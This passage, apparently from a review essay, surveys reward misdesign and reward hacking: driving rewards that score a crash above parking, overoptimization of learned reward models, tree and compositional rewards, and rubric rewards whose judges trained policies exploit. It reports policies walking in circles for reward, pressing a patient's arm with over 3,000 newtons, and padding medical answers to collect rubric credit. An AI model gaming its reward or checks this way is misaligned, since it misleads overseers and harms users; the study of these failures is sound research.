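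When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, g could fix the ranking either by raising the reward of the better behaviour or by lowering that of the worse one. The method favours the second option by penalizing corrections to the better behaviour. It also penalizes corrections to pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly. Both penalties fade over the cycles. In the merging case, g should therefore learn mainly to lower the reward of cars that block the ramp.

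The tests used the traffic, COVID-19 and diabetes simulations, and a small grid world in which a robot should water tomatoes but can instead visit a square that makes them look watered. In all four, the repaired rewards did at least as well as every alternative, including methods that learn a whole reward from people's choices. A reward can therefore become much more complex while becoming less exploitable.

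One of the alternatives adds the same kind of network to the same proxy, but chooses its pairs differently and has no penalties on g. It did significantly worse for at least part of the process in every simulation except traffic. The two repaired rewards have the same form, so the difference in performance must come from how the methods collected and used the judgments, not from the rewards' complexity.

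The judgments came from a program that used the true reward with some random error, not from people. The experimenters ran each method only three times. When they optimized the repaired reward for longer, the true reward held steady or improved in the traffic and COVID-19 simulations but eventually fell in the diabetes simulation, so the repaired reward was still exploitable there.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

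Outside such experiments, designers have no true reward to check against. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the rewards in 19 papers that trained simulated or real cars, and examined ten in detail. One of its tests compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine rewards for which both scores could be calculated, seven gave the crash a higher score, though one of these was for a racing game.

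The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA is one of the seven. As Knox and colleagues describe it, the car earns 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour of speed it gains. It loses up to 2 for being on the pavement, up to 2 for being in the wrong lane, and up to 0.00002 for collision damage. Advancing a fiftieth of a millimetre offsets the largest collision penalty, so a car that drives 500 metres and then wrecks itself still earns about 500, while a parked car earns nothing.

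The content of the terms separates the rewards that pass the test from those that fail better than the number of terms does. All seven failing rewards give the car credit for its speed or for the distance it covers along the way, and neither of the two passing rewards does. Both passing rewards have three terms and six of the failing ones have four or more, which seems to favor short rewards, but the seventh failing reward, the racing game's, is the shortest of all. In its simplest version, it is just the car's speed along the track.

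Knox and colleagues make a similar distinction between terms that measure outcomes, such as collisions or arriving at the destination, and terms that encourage behaviour the designer thinks will help, such as overtaking or staying in the middle of the lane. Trading one outcome for another can be worthwhile if the weights are right, but a behaviour term can pull the car away from good driving. The racing team reported that its cars took poor lines, partly because they were rewarded for staying in the centre of the track. At least 13 of the 19 papers used behaviour terms.

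Knox and colleagues also warn against leaving outcomes out of the reward, and they list eight kinds that matter in driving, including fuel use, wear on the vehicle and the passengers' experience. Someone following their advice would remove some terms from a typical reward and add others.

The two rewards that passed the parking test are still far from safe. One, for crossing intersections, gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A car that doesn't move during the 20 seconds allowed gets −1. If we ignore the small time penalty on the drive itself, driving scores better than waiting when fewer than about 18% of trips end in a crash.

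Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do in the United States. Most of the nine penalize collisions, but far too lightly, so wrong weights can matter a great deal even when a reward includes the important terms.

### How designers choose the weights

Eight of the teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum, then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they suspect that this tuning had removed them. But the tuning may fit the reward to one algorithm and one length of training, and how the reward would perform under others may be unknown.

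Designers usually replace a sparse reward with a more informative one, but the new reward can be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in computational experiments, reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They also found overfitting when they observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions.

The experts typically judged each action in each situation separately, by how good it was compared with the others. Reinforcement learning adds rewards up over time, so rewards that look sensible individually can specify the wrong task. The rubbish-collecting robot's bonus for standing in the doorway is an example.

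A reward function with more weights is presumably easier to overfit, as a statistical model with more parameters is. But a designer can overfit a single weight too, and the risk may depend a lot on how many different conditions the designer tests.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, simplified the designer's job instead of the reward. They asked people to set the weights of a reward that a robot would use in several environments. Designers usually look for one set of weights that works everywhere, but fixing the behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. In the alternative, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and a program infers a common reward from them. The program assumes that each separate reward led to good behaviour in the environment it was written for.

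Ratner and colleagues compared designing a separate reward for each environment with designing one reward for all of them. They tested this on navigation in a grid world, with 30 participants, and on a robot arm that had to move around a person and fragile objects. Designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and the robot's shortfall from the best possible true reward in new environments was 69.8% smaller. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the features that mattered. People therefore seem to design better rewards when they have fewer things to consider at once, although the robot's final reward still covers every feature.

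### Rewards written by language models

Researchers now also have language models do the trial and error. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote reward functions for small puzzle worlds. In one, DoorKey, an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The table shows the average percentage of successful attempts over ten training runs. "Revised" means the language model could change its reward up to three times after seeing the results of short training runs.

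| Puzzle | Reward for success only | Language model, first attempt | Language model, revised | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8×8) | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

In DoorKey, the agent didn't exploit the shortest reward, but it had almost nothing to learn from because it hardly ever reached the goal. Adding terms to the reward solved that problem. In LavaGap and FourRooms, the shortest reward did best. The revised column overstates the value of revision, because the language model also received better instructions for those rewards. When Wang and colleagues gave equally good instructions for the first attempts, none of the six differences they tested was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

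One of the rewards for DoorKey led to clear reward hacking. It gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles. The agent collected a high reward but solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time.

Another failure looks even worse but probably isn't reward hacking. Wang and colleagues added an exploration bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, to the rewards written by the language model. Success in DoorKey fell from 58.3% to 0.1%. Success was also 0.1% with the bonus but without the language model's reward, so the bonus didn't help agents learn this puzzle. The bonus also shrinks as situations become familiar, so an agent can't collect it indefinitely, the way it can collect other rewards by walking in circles. Most likely, the bonus disrupted learning. A fall in success isn't enough to establish reward hacking, which also requires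 the proxy reward to rise.

Confusing the two can lead designers to simplify a reward for no good reason. Wang and colleagues used an automatic check that warned of possible hacking whenever the reward was high and the success rate low. Two simulated running tasks had no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and the warning appeared every time. The language model responded by removing useful terms from the reward. The check may also have given false warnings in KeyCorridor, where average success rose from 71% to 100% without it, but each version had only three runs.

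*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods of this kind on simulated robot tasks. Most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights. The study tests 30 choices about how to run the process, but not the length of the reward.

It measures how far the generated rewards are from the ones supplied with the benchmarks, using a distance similar to the one Skalse, Motwani and colleagues studied. In their experiments, a smaller distance went with a smaller loss. Here, the correlation between distance and performance was close to zero (−0.08 in one group of tasks and 0.08 in another). The findings are compatible because the earlier result concerned the loss from optimizing one reward instead of another, while performance here also depended on how much a policy could learn from the reward in a limited time.

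The benchmarks' own rewards were exploitable even though they have several terms. The reward for a walking humanoid multiplies scores for posture, speed and low effort, so a good score on one can't make up for a zero on another. Yet simple scripted movements, such as hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place, earned high rewards on the walking and crawling tasks. Of 67 trained policies for these tasks, 9 scored above 75% on the benchmark's reward, and the human raters, two of the study's authors, judged all 9 unnatural. An unnatural gait is a failure only if the designer cares how the robot walks.

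A clearer example is a task in which a robot has to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. The benchmark's reward has terms for distance, orientation, speed, contact force and effort. One policy that scored well on this reward pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, which is about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

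## Experiments with learned reward models of different complexity

The rewards in the previous experiments had few enough weights for a designer to adjust by hand, whereas a learned reward model may have billions of parameters. Two experiments on language models seem to give conflicting results on whether having more parameters makes a reward model more exploitable. In one, larger reward models withstood more optimization than smaller ones. In the other, a reward with 14 fitted weights withstood more than a network with three billion.

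### Fitting a reward to pairwise choices

People usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each answer a mark. To train a reward model, developers therefore show people pairs of answers to the same question and record which one they choose. They assume that people choose more consistently when the difference in quality is larger. The usual formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model:

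probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

where r is the score from the reward model. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A is one point ahead it is 73%, and if A is two points ahead it is 88%. Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability of the actual choice. If people chose the answer that the model scored two points higher, the penalty is 0.13, and if they chose the other one, it is 2.13. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

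Detecting overoptimization requires a measure closer to the true reward than the proxy is, and asking people to judge thousands of outputs at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use a large reward model in place of human judges. This gold model labels pairs of outputs, and smaller proxy models learn from its labels. They then optimize a policy against a proxy and score the results with the gold model. Overoptimization begins when the gold score starts to fall while the proxy score is still rising.

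### Larger reward models withstand more optimization

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. In the main comparison, every proxy was trained on the same 90,000 labelled pairs, and the policy had 1.2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues optimized the policy by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

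They measured optimization by how far the policy's answers had moved from those of the original policy, using a standard statistical measure called KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, this equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. It is 0 for a single answer, 1.8 for best-of-16, 4.5 for best-of-256 and 10 for best-of-60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely followed

d × (α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

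d × (α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α determines how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β determines how strongly further optimization works against it. With invented values of 0.8 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at 0.8, when n is about 150. If β is only 0.1, it peaks at 1.6, when n is about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found it also predicted results up to n = 60,000.

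β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted all the proxies, so policies trained against larger reward models improved about as much at first but lost less of that improvement later. If complexity is measured by the number of adjustable parameters, the more complex rewards were less exploitable.

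The two coefficients may reflect different faults in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Picking answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for lucky noise, so only half of the apparent improvement is real. This kind of noise shrinks the gain but never makes the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

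More data also helped. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Weak evidence suggested that two proxies that predict new comparisons equally well are equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If so, the number of parameters affects robustness only by affecting accuracy.

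Policy size mattered less in the experiments by Gao and colleagues than in the simulations by Pan and colleagues, where several rewards failed only once policies were large enough. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

This experiment may make large reward models look better than they are, because the gold model was a large network with the same architecture as the proxies. A larger proxy may imitate such a model better than it would imitate people. The gold labels also contained no random errors. As Gao and colleagues point out, this set-up cannot detect differences between what labellers choose and what they want.

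### Fourteen weights on readable features

*Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model that a person can partly interpret. A language model scores each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as whether it is factually correct, detailed enough or biased, and the answer's length is a fourteenth feature. The reward is a weighted sum of the 14 scores, and only the weights are fitted to people's choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

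The main comparison was between the compositional reward model and a conventional one, both built on Flan-T5-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters. Training the conventional model adjusted all of these parameters to fit the choices. In the compositional model, they stayed fixed and Flan-T5-XL was used only to score features. Go and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 for the scoring.

They tested for overoptimization in the same way as Gao and colleagues, with gold models that other developers had trained on larger datasets. As n rose to 256, the gap between the proxy and gold scores grew more slowly for the compositional reward. The correlation in the table measures how consistently the average gold score rose with the average proxy score as n increased. The table also shows how often the language model Claude 2, acting as a judge, preferred the best of 16 answers to a random one of the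 16. One dataset consists of conversations with an AI assistant, and the other of posts and replies from online forums.

| Reward | Win rate, assistant | Win rate, forums | Correlation, assistant | Correlation, forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 weights, features marked by GPT-3.5 | 0.810 | 0.672 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| 14 weights, features marked by Flan-T5 | 0.742 | 0.580 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Flan-T5 with all parameters fitted | 0.588 | 0.564 | 0.665 | 0.057 |

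The win-rate advantage is clear on the assistant data, but on the forum data the difference between 0.580 and 0.564 is much smaller than the standard errors of about 0.04. The correlations are more striking because, on the forum data, choosing among more answers kept raising the conventional model's score but had almost no consistent effect on the gold score. The GPT-3.5 row is less reliable than the others because it comes from a single trial and Go and colleagues tested that version only up to best-of-16.

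Only the top layer of the compositional reward is simple, so this isn't a case of a 14-parameter reward beating a 3-billion-parameter one. A policy can still exploit errors in the language model's marks. In one of the paper's examples, an answer attributes the Mona Lisa to "Gian Lorenzo da Sica in the late 18th century". GPT-3.5 gave it an above-average mark for factual accuracy and the same mark for detail as a correct answer.

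The number of features seems to explain little of the result. On the assistant data, the win rate was 0.707 when Flan-T5 scored only "helpfulness", 0.754 with six features and 0.742 with all 14, with standard errors around 0.03. The conventional model's win rate was 0.588, so most of the advantage came from prompting a language model for scores instead of retraining it. Go and colleagues suggest that their dataset was too small for the conventional model to do well. The comparison used only best-of-16, so it doesn't show whether extra features help under stronger optimization.

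The weights do let a person inspect the reward. With Flan-T5 scoring the answers, the largest weight, 0.42, is on taking the user's context into account. Readability has a weight of −0.12 and relevance −0.06. These negative weights could mean that people preferred answers that were harder to read and less relevant, but because the features overlap, they may only correct for other features that already count the same qualities. Telling which explanation is right would take further tests. Length has a positive weight, so in principle the reward rises with every extra word, without limit. The only check on this is a score for not being too long, which can't fall below 1.

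### Noise and representation

The two findings are compatible if a learned reward has two sources of error. Noise error comes from fitting the accidents of a particular set of comparisons, so a different set would have led to different mistakes. Representation error would remain even with unlimited comparisons, because the model can't express what people care about. A reward with few fitted weights has little room for noise error but may have a large representation error. A large network usually has more noise error and less representation error.

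As an invented example, suppose that a small reward model trained on M comparisons has a total error of 0.20 + 100/M, and a large one has a total error of 0.05 + 3,000/M. With 10,000 comparisons, about as many as Go et al. used, the small model has the lower error (0.21 versus 0.35). With 90,000, about as many as Gao et al. used, the large model has the lower error (0.08 versus 0.20).

Go and colleagues measured noise error almost directly. They fitted each kind of reward model twice, on non-overlapping sets of 10,000 comparisons. They used one copy to choose the best of n answers and checked whether the other copy also scored those answers highly. The two compositional models agreed much more closely than the two conventional ones, and needed only about 500 comparisons to become consistent. When two conventional models agree on ordinary answers but disagree on the extreme ones that best-of-n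 sampling selects, at least one of them is rewarding a chance feature of its training data.

If noise is the conventional model's problem, more data should help, and the results are consistent with this. One of the gold models, a fully fitted network trained on a larger dataset, had a win rate of 0.829 on the assistant data, compared with 0.742 for the compositional reward, which fits 14 weights to Flan-T5's marks. On the forum data, the corresponding gold model had a win rate of 0.619, compared with 0.580 for the compositional reward. Representation also mattered, as the compositional reward steadily improved when Go and colleagues used larger versions of Flan-T5 as the marker, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, while keeping the number of fitted weights the same.

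This account doesn't imply that noise error simply grows with the number of parameters. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, large proxies did at least as well as small ones even with little data, probably because larger language models have learned more about text before they are trained on any comparisons. The more useful distinction is between what a reward takes from earlier training and what it must learn from people's choices. The compositional reward takes nearly everything from earlier training.

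*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about representation error. It studies methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, so the policy itself contains an implicit reward. In a summarization task, a 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while a 6.9-billion-parameter model was much less prone to it. Summary length also explained more of the smaller model's implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features such as length. Because the policy and the reward are the same network in these methods, the experiment can't separate the effects of their sizes.

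### Work since 2025

The models in these studies are now several generations old, and later work has mostly examined the data and the features instead of repeating the comparison of sizes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If K is the largest KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons, and p the chance that any given answer is relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in true reward is at most

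σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

With little optimization, the KL divergence K limits the gain. Beyond a certain point, the amount of data limits it instead, and further optimization can't raise that limit. If p is 0.01, 10,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.3σ and 100,000 support at most 3.9σ, so ten times as much data raises the limit by only about 20%. The data become the limit at a KL divergence roughly equal to that of best-of-550 sampling in the first case and best-of-5,400 in the second.

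The bound holds however the designer turns the comparisons into a reward, so under these assumptions neither a larger network nor a more readable formula can exceed it. But the assumptions leave out prior knowledge. With no comparisons, the bound allows no gain, whereas the single "helpfulness" score from Flan-T5 achieved a win rate of 0.707 while needing almost no comparisons. Simple rewards built on capable language models may do well because they add information that the comparisons don't contain.

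Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and optimized against them with up to best-of-8,192 sampling. The highest gold score each proxy reached rose almost exactly with the square root of the logarithm of M, and the pattern persisted when a third of the labels were wrong. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues varied the proxies' size to check that the formula still held, rather than to find out which size was most robust.

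A weakness of compositional rewards is that someone has to think of the features. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) automated this step in *Dataset Featurization*. In their method, a language model compares texts and proposes yes-or-no descriptions of them. The program removes near-duplicates, then repeatedly adds the description that most helps another language model predict the original texts. Preference models built on these features were about as accurate and robust as ones built on the features Go and colleagues wrote by hand.

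This makes it easier to lengthen a readable reward, and less dependent on what a designer remembers. But a feature that helps to reconstruct a text may have little to do with its quality, and knowing about a rare but serious fault may help very little with reconstruction. The method as described also discards any feature found in fewer than 5% of the texts, although users can change this threshold. Rubric rewards, in which a language model marks answers against a written checklist, raise similar questions about who chooses the criteria.

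### Rewards in the form of trees

Tree-structured rewards can be readable in full, unlike compositional rewards, which still depend on a network that nobody can read. A tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to the situation, such as whether a car is within a certain distance of its goal. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf with a fixed reward. Like other learned rewards, a tree can be fitted to pairwise choices.

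*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) compared reward trees of around 20 leaves with neural networks on three simulated flying tasks. The reward models learned from 1,000 choices between pairs of flights, made by a program with a known true reward. The table shows how much true reward was lost by training on the learned reward instead of the true one. A loss of 0 means the learned reward worked as well as the true one, and a loss of 1 means the result was no better than flying at random. The last column counts the terms in each true reward. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) gives the true rewards in full.

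| Task | Loss with neural network | Loss with tree | Terms in the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow another aircraft | 0.000 | 0.120 | 3 |
| Chase another aircraft | −0.030 | 0.040 | 4 |
| Approach a runway | 0.014 | 0.050 | 15 |

The trees did slightly worse on every task, and their disadvantage was largest on the task with the shortest true reward. That reward is a weighted sum, which changes smoothly, and a tree can only approximate smooth change with a series of steps. A reward with a simple formula may therefore require a complicated tree. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that, with only three tasks, the trend could be a coincidence. They also found that the networks' advantage tended to shrink when there were fewer choices or when more of the choices were wrong, as the noise explanation would predict.

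This experiment measured the true reward, so severe hacking would have shown up as a large loss. But the program kept supplying new choices as the policy learned, so mistakes in the learned reward could be corrected along the way. The experiment didn't test how exploitable the finished trees would be under increasing optimization pressure.

An earlier paper, *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022), came closer to such a test. Bewley and Lecue had one person judge pairs of attempts while a policy was learning, then fixed the reward tree after 100 attempts and continued training. In both tasks, the policy soon scored well on the tree, but its true performance gradually declined. In the first task, landing a spacecraft, the tree gave a high reward for being close to the ground at any speed, so the policy learned to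 crash. In the second, a maze with food at the end, the area with the highest reward was larger than the food, and the policy sometimes stopped just short of the food.

The policies exploited these rewards even though the rewards were readable. When Bewley and Lecue spread the same amount of feedback over a longer part of training, the decline disappeared. The new landing tree rewarded a slow descent and penalized a fast one. The person giving feedback had seen what the policy was doing and could correct it, so the timing of the feedback mattered more than the form of the reward.

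The trees did make failures easier to explain. In a driving task, Bewley and Lecue trained a tree on the judgments of 62 people, and the resulting policies sometimes ignored the goal. The tree penalized leaving a narrow corridor and, in some positions, rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right and drove straight ahead in most of the successful examples, so the tree treated a common feature of successful drives as a cause of success. One attempt ranked in the top tenth by learned reward even though the car drove straight ahead with the goal behind it.

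Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, asked whether a reader can find faults in a learned reward before any policy is trained on it. In one task, a policy must balance a pole on a moving cart and keep the cart on its track. The pole nearly always fell in the training examples before the cart reached the end of the track, so the data contained almost no information about the track. From the usual starting position, policies trained on a decision-tree reward lasted 191 to 200 of the 200 time steps on average, compared with 156 for a neural network reward. When the cart started near the edge, the decision-tree policies lasted about 8 steps and the neural network policies about 21, while a policy trained on the true reward lasted 172.

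Neither the tree reward nor the network reward captured the limit on the cart's position. A reader could see this in the tree before training a policy, because hardly any of its splits depended on position. Kalra and Brown found the fault in the network only after training and testing a policy.

Kalra and Brown found a similar fault in the tree for Beam Rider, a video game in which the player shoots enemy ships. The screen flashes yellow both when the player destroys a ship and when the player loses a life, and the tree gave these flashes no reward. Several policies learned to sit at one side of the screen and never fire, which kept them alive but scored no points. Policies trained on a neural network reward did the same. The tree was therefore no harder to exploit than the network, but it let them notice the problem before training.

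Making the reward easier to read also reduced performance. In this kind of tree, each question sends an input left or right with some probability, so the reward can be either a blend of the values at all the leaves or the value at the most likely leaf. A reader can trace a reward to a few decisions only if it comes from a single leaf, but Kalra and Brown got their best results in the video games with the blend. They also found a tree with 16 leaves hard to interpret when its inputs were images of handwritten digits, whereas the aircraft trees remained readable with around 20 leaves because their questions were about named quantities such as altitude and distance.

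## Experiments with checklist rewards

For open-ended tasks such as giving medical advice, developers often reward a language model using a rubric, a written checklist of weighted criteria. A second language model, the judge, reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. Rubrics test both positions because a person can read every criterion, but there are usually many of them. In the experiments below, policies exploited the judge's mistakes. They also hacked rubrics that the judge applied well, by neglecting qualities that no criterion covered and collecting points on easy criteria instead of important ones.

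### From a checklist to a number

Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and the rubric for this question has four criteria:

- says when the baby needs urgent care (weight 5);
- explains how to take the baby's temperature (weight 2);
- mentions fluids (weight 2);
- recommends aspirin, which is dangerous for babies (weight −3).

The judge answers yes or no for each criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the reward is the total weight of the desirable criteria that the answer meets and the undesirable ones that it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Undesirable criteria have negative weights, but the calculation uses their absolute values, so the reward is between 0 and 1.

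An answer that only explains when to seek urgent care gets (5 + 3)/12, or 0.67, because it also avoids recommending aspirin. An answer that covers temperature and fluids but not urgent care gets 7/12, or 0.58. If the designer adds two criteria with a weight of 2 each, for advice on clothing and on rest, and the second answer meets both, its reward rises to 11/16, or 0.69, while the first answer's falls to 8/16, or 0.50. The second answer now ranks higher, even though each new criterion is reasonable by itself.

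The usual training method has the policy write several answers to the same prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Training on these two answers with the longer rubric would teach the policy to leave out the urgent advice.

Designers nevertheless have good reasons to write long rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends covering accuracy, logic, completeness, style and safety, with negative criteria for common or dangerous errors and larger weights for the most important criteria. The training set in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) has 10 to 40 criteria for each prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites technical reports suggesting that developers increasingly train production models on such criteria.

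The weights are easy to read but can be misleading. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that equally weighted criteria may contribute unequally even when the judge correctly tells good answers from bad ones. For example, if a judge that gives scores instead of yes or no gives 0.9 for meeting one criterion and 0.1 for missing it, but 0.6 and 0.4 for another, the first criterion affects the reward four times as much.

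### Mistakes by the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues separated errors in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) marking its answers. A panel of three stronger models also marked the answers against the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of scientific ones, and the strong judge on 92% of both.

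Every 25 training steps, the experimenters took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to get credit and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of training, most of the policy's new credit was therefore undeserved, according to the panel. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

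Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these wrong credits by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge inferred something that the answer didn't state, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

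Fan and Yoon (2026) show in *MetaRubric* that some verdicts depend little on the answer's content. They took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited on some criterion and had another language model remove everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Some of that credit may have been deserved, because the other model may not have deleted all the relevant content. In one example, the rubric required the answer to ask where a patient lives, and the judge gave credit to an answer that only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions.

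Someone reading that rubric would have no reason to expect the exploit, because only the top layer of the reward is readable, as with the 14 weights that Go and colleagues fitted.

### Gaps in the rubric

A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with answers from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric.

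The panel also rated the answers on seven-point scales without the rubric. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02, and by more than twice as much with the weak judge.

These rubrics were long, with 12,956 criteria across a sample of 500 prompts, or about 26 per prompt. But 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to check that a claim was true or that something undesirable was absent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and absence criteria that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

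We would expect this from the theorem on omitted attributes if completeness competes with brevity and accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics end up unbalanced because a designer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but can hardly list every way an answer might be misleading, bloated or off the point.

They caution that their evidence for this mechanism is correlational. Answers became longer and contained more false claims as the policy met more of the inclusion criteria, but they did not change the balance of the rubric to see whether quality recovered. They also trained each configuration only once. The panel consists of language models, which may share some of the judges' faults.

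One way to find gaps in a rubric is to attack it before training. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write bad answers that satisfy every criterion, then revise the rubric to catch them. In their simplest example, the question is about the capital of France, and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full reward until the revision adds a criterion for the location.

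They measured how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher reward. Rubrics that a language model wrote in one attempt did so 70.1% of the time, and rubrics that were attacked and then revised did so 77.1% of the time. The figure was only 72.8% when the rubrics were revised using constructed answers that weren't designed to exploit them. The attacked and revised rubrics also gave the best results after training in 13 of 15 settings. These tests measured accuracy and performance rather than hacking, but they suggest that criteria aimed at a known exploit help more than general refinements.

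### The same criteria, combined differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that adding up the criteria is itself a major cause of reward hacking. Its experiments kept the wording of the criteria fixed and changed only how the reward combined them. The main policy was a 4-billion-parameter language model trained on medical questions.

The experimenters scored it in two ways on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. "Coverage" measures how well answers meet the detailed criteria for each case, which are the same kind that training rewards. "Appropriateness" measures whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user, using separate criteria that physicians agreed on. One of these requires that an answer not bury an emergency referral in other text. A language model graded answers against both sets of criteria. Each table row for a trained model is an average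 over three training runs.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
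| Full method: rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Full method, with only one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Under the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by 28.1. The trained policy wrote answers about four times as long as the untrained model's. When asked about a baby with a fever, it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Length alone didn't cause the drop in appropriateness, since answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate.

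Grouping the same criteria, and giving credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. The full method also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. It recovered slightly more, but appropriateness was still 17.3 points below the untrained model's.

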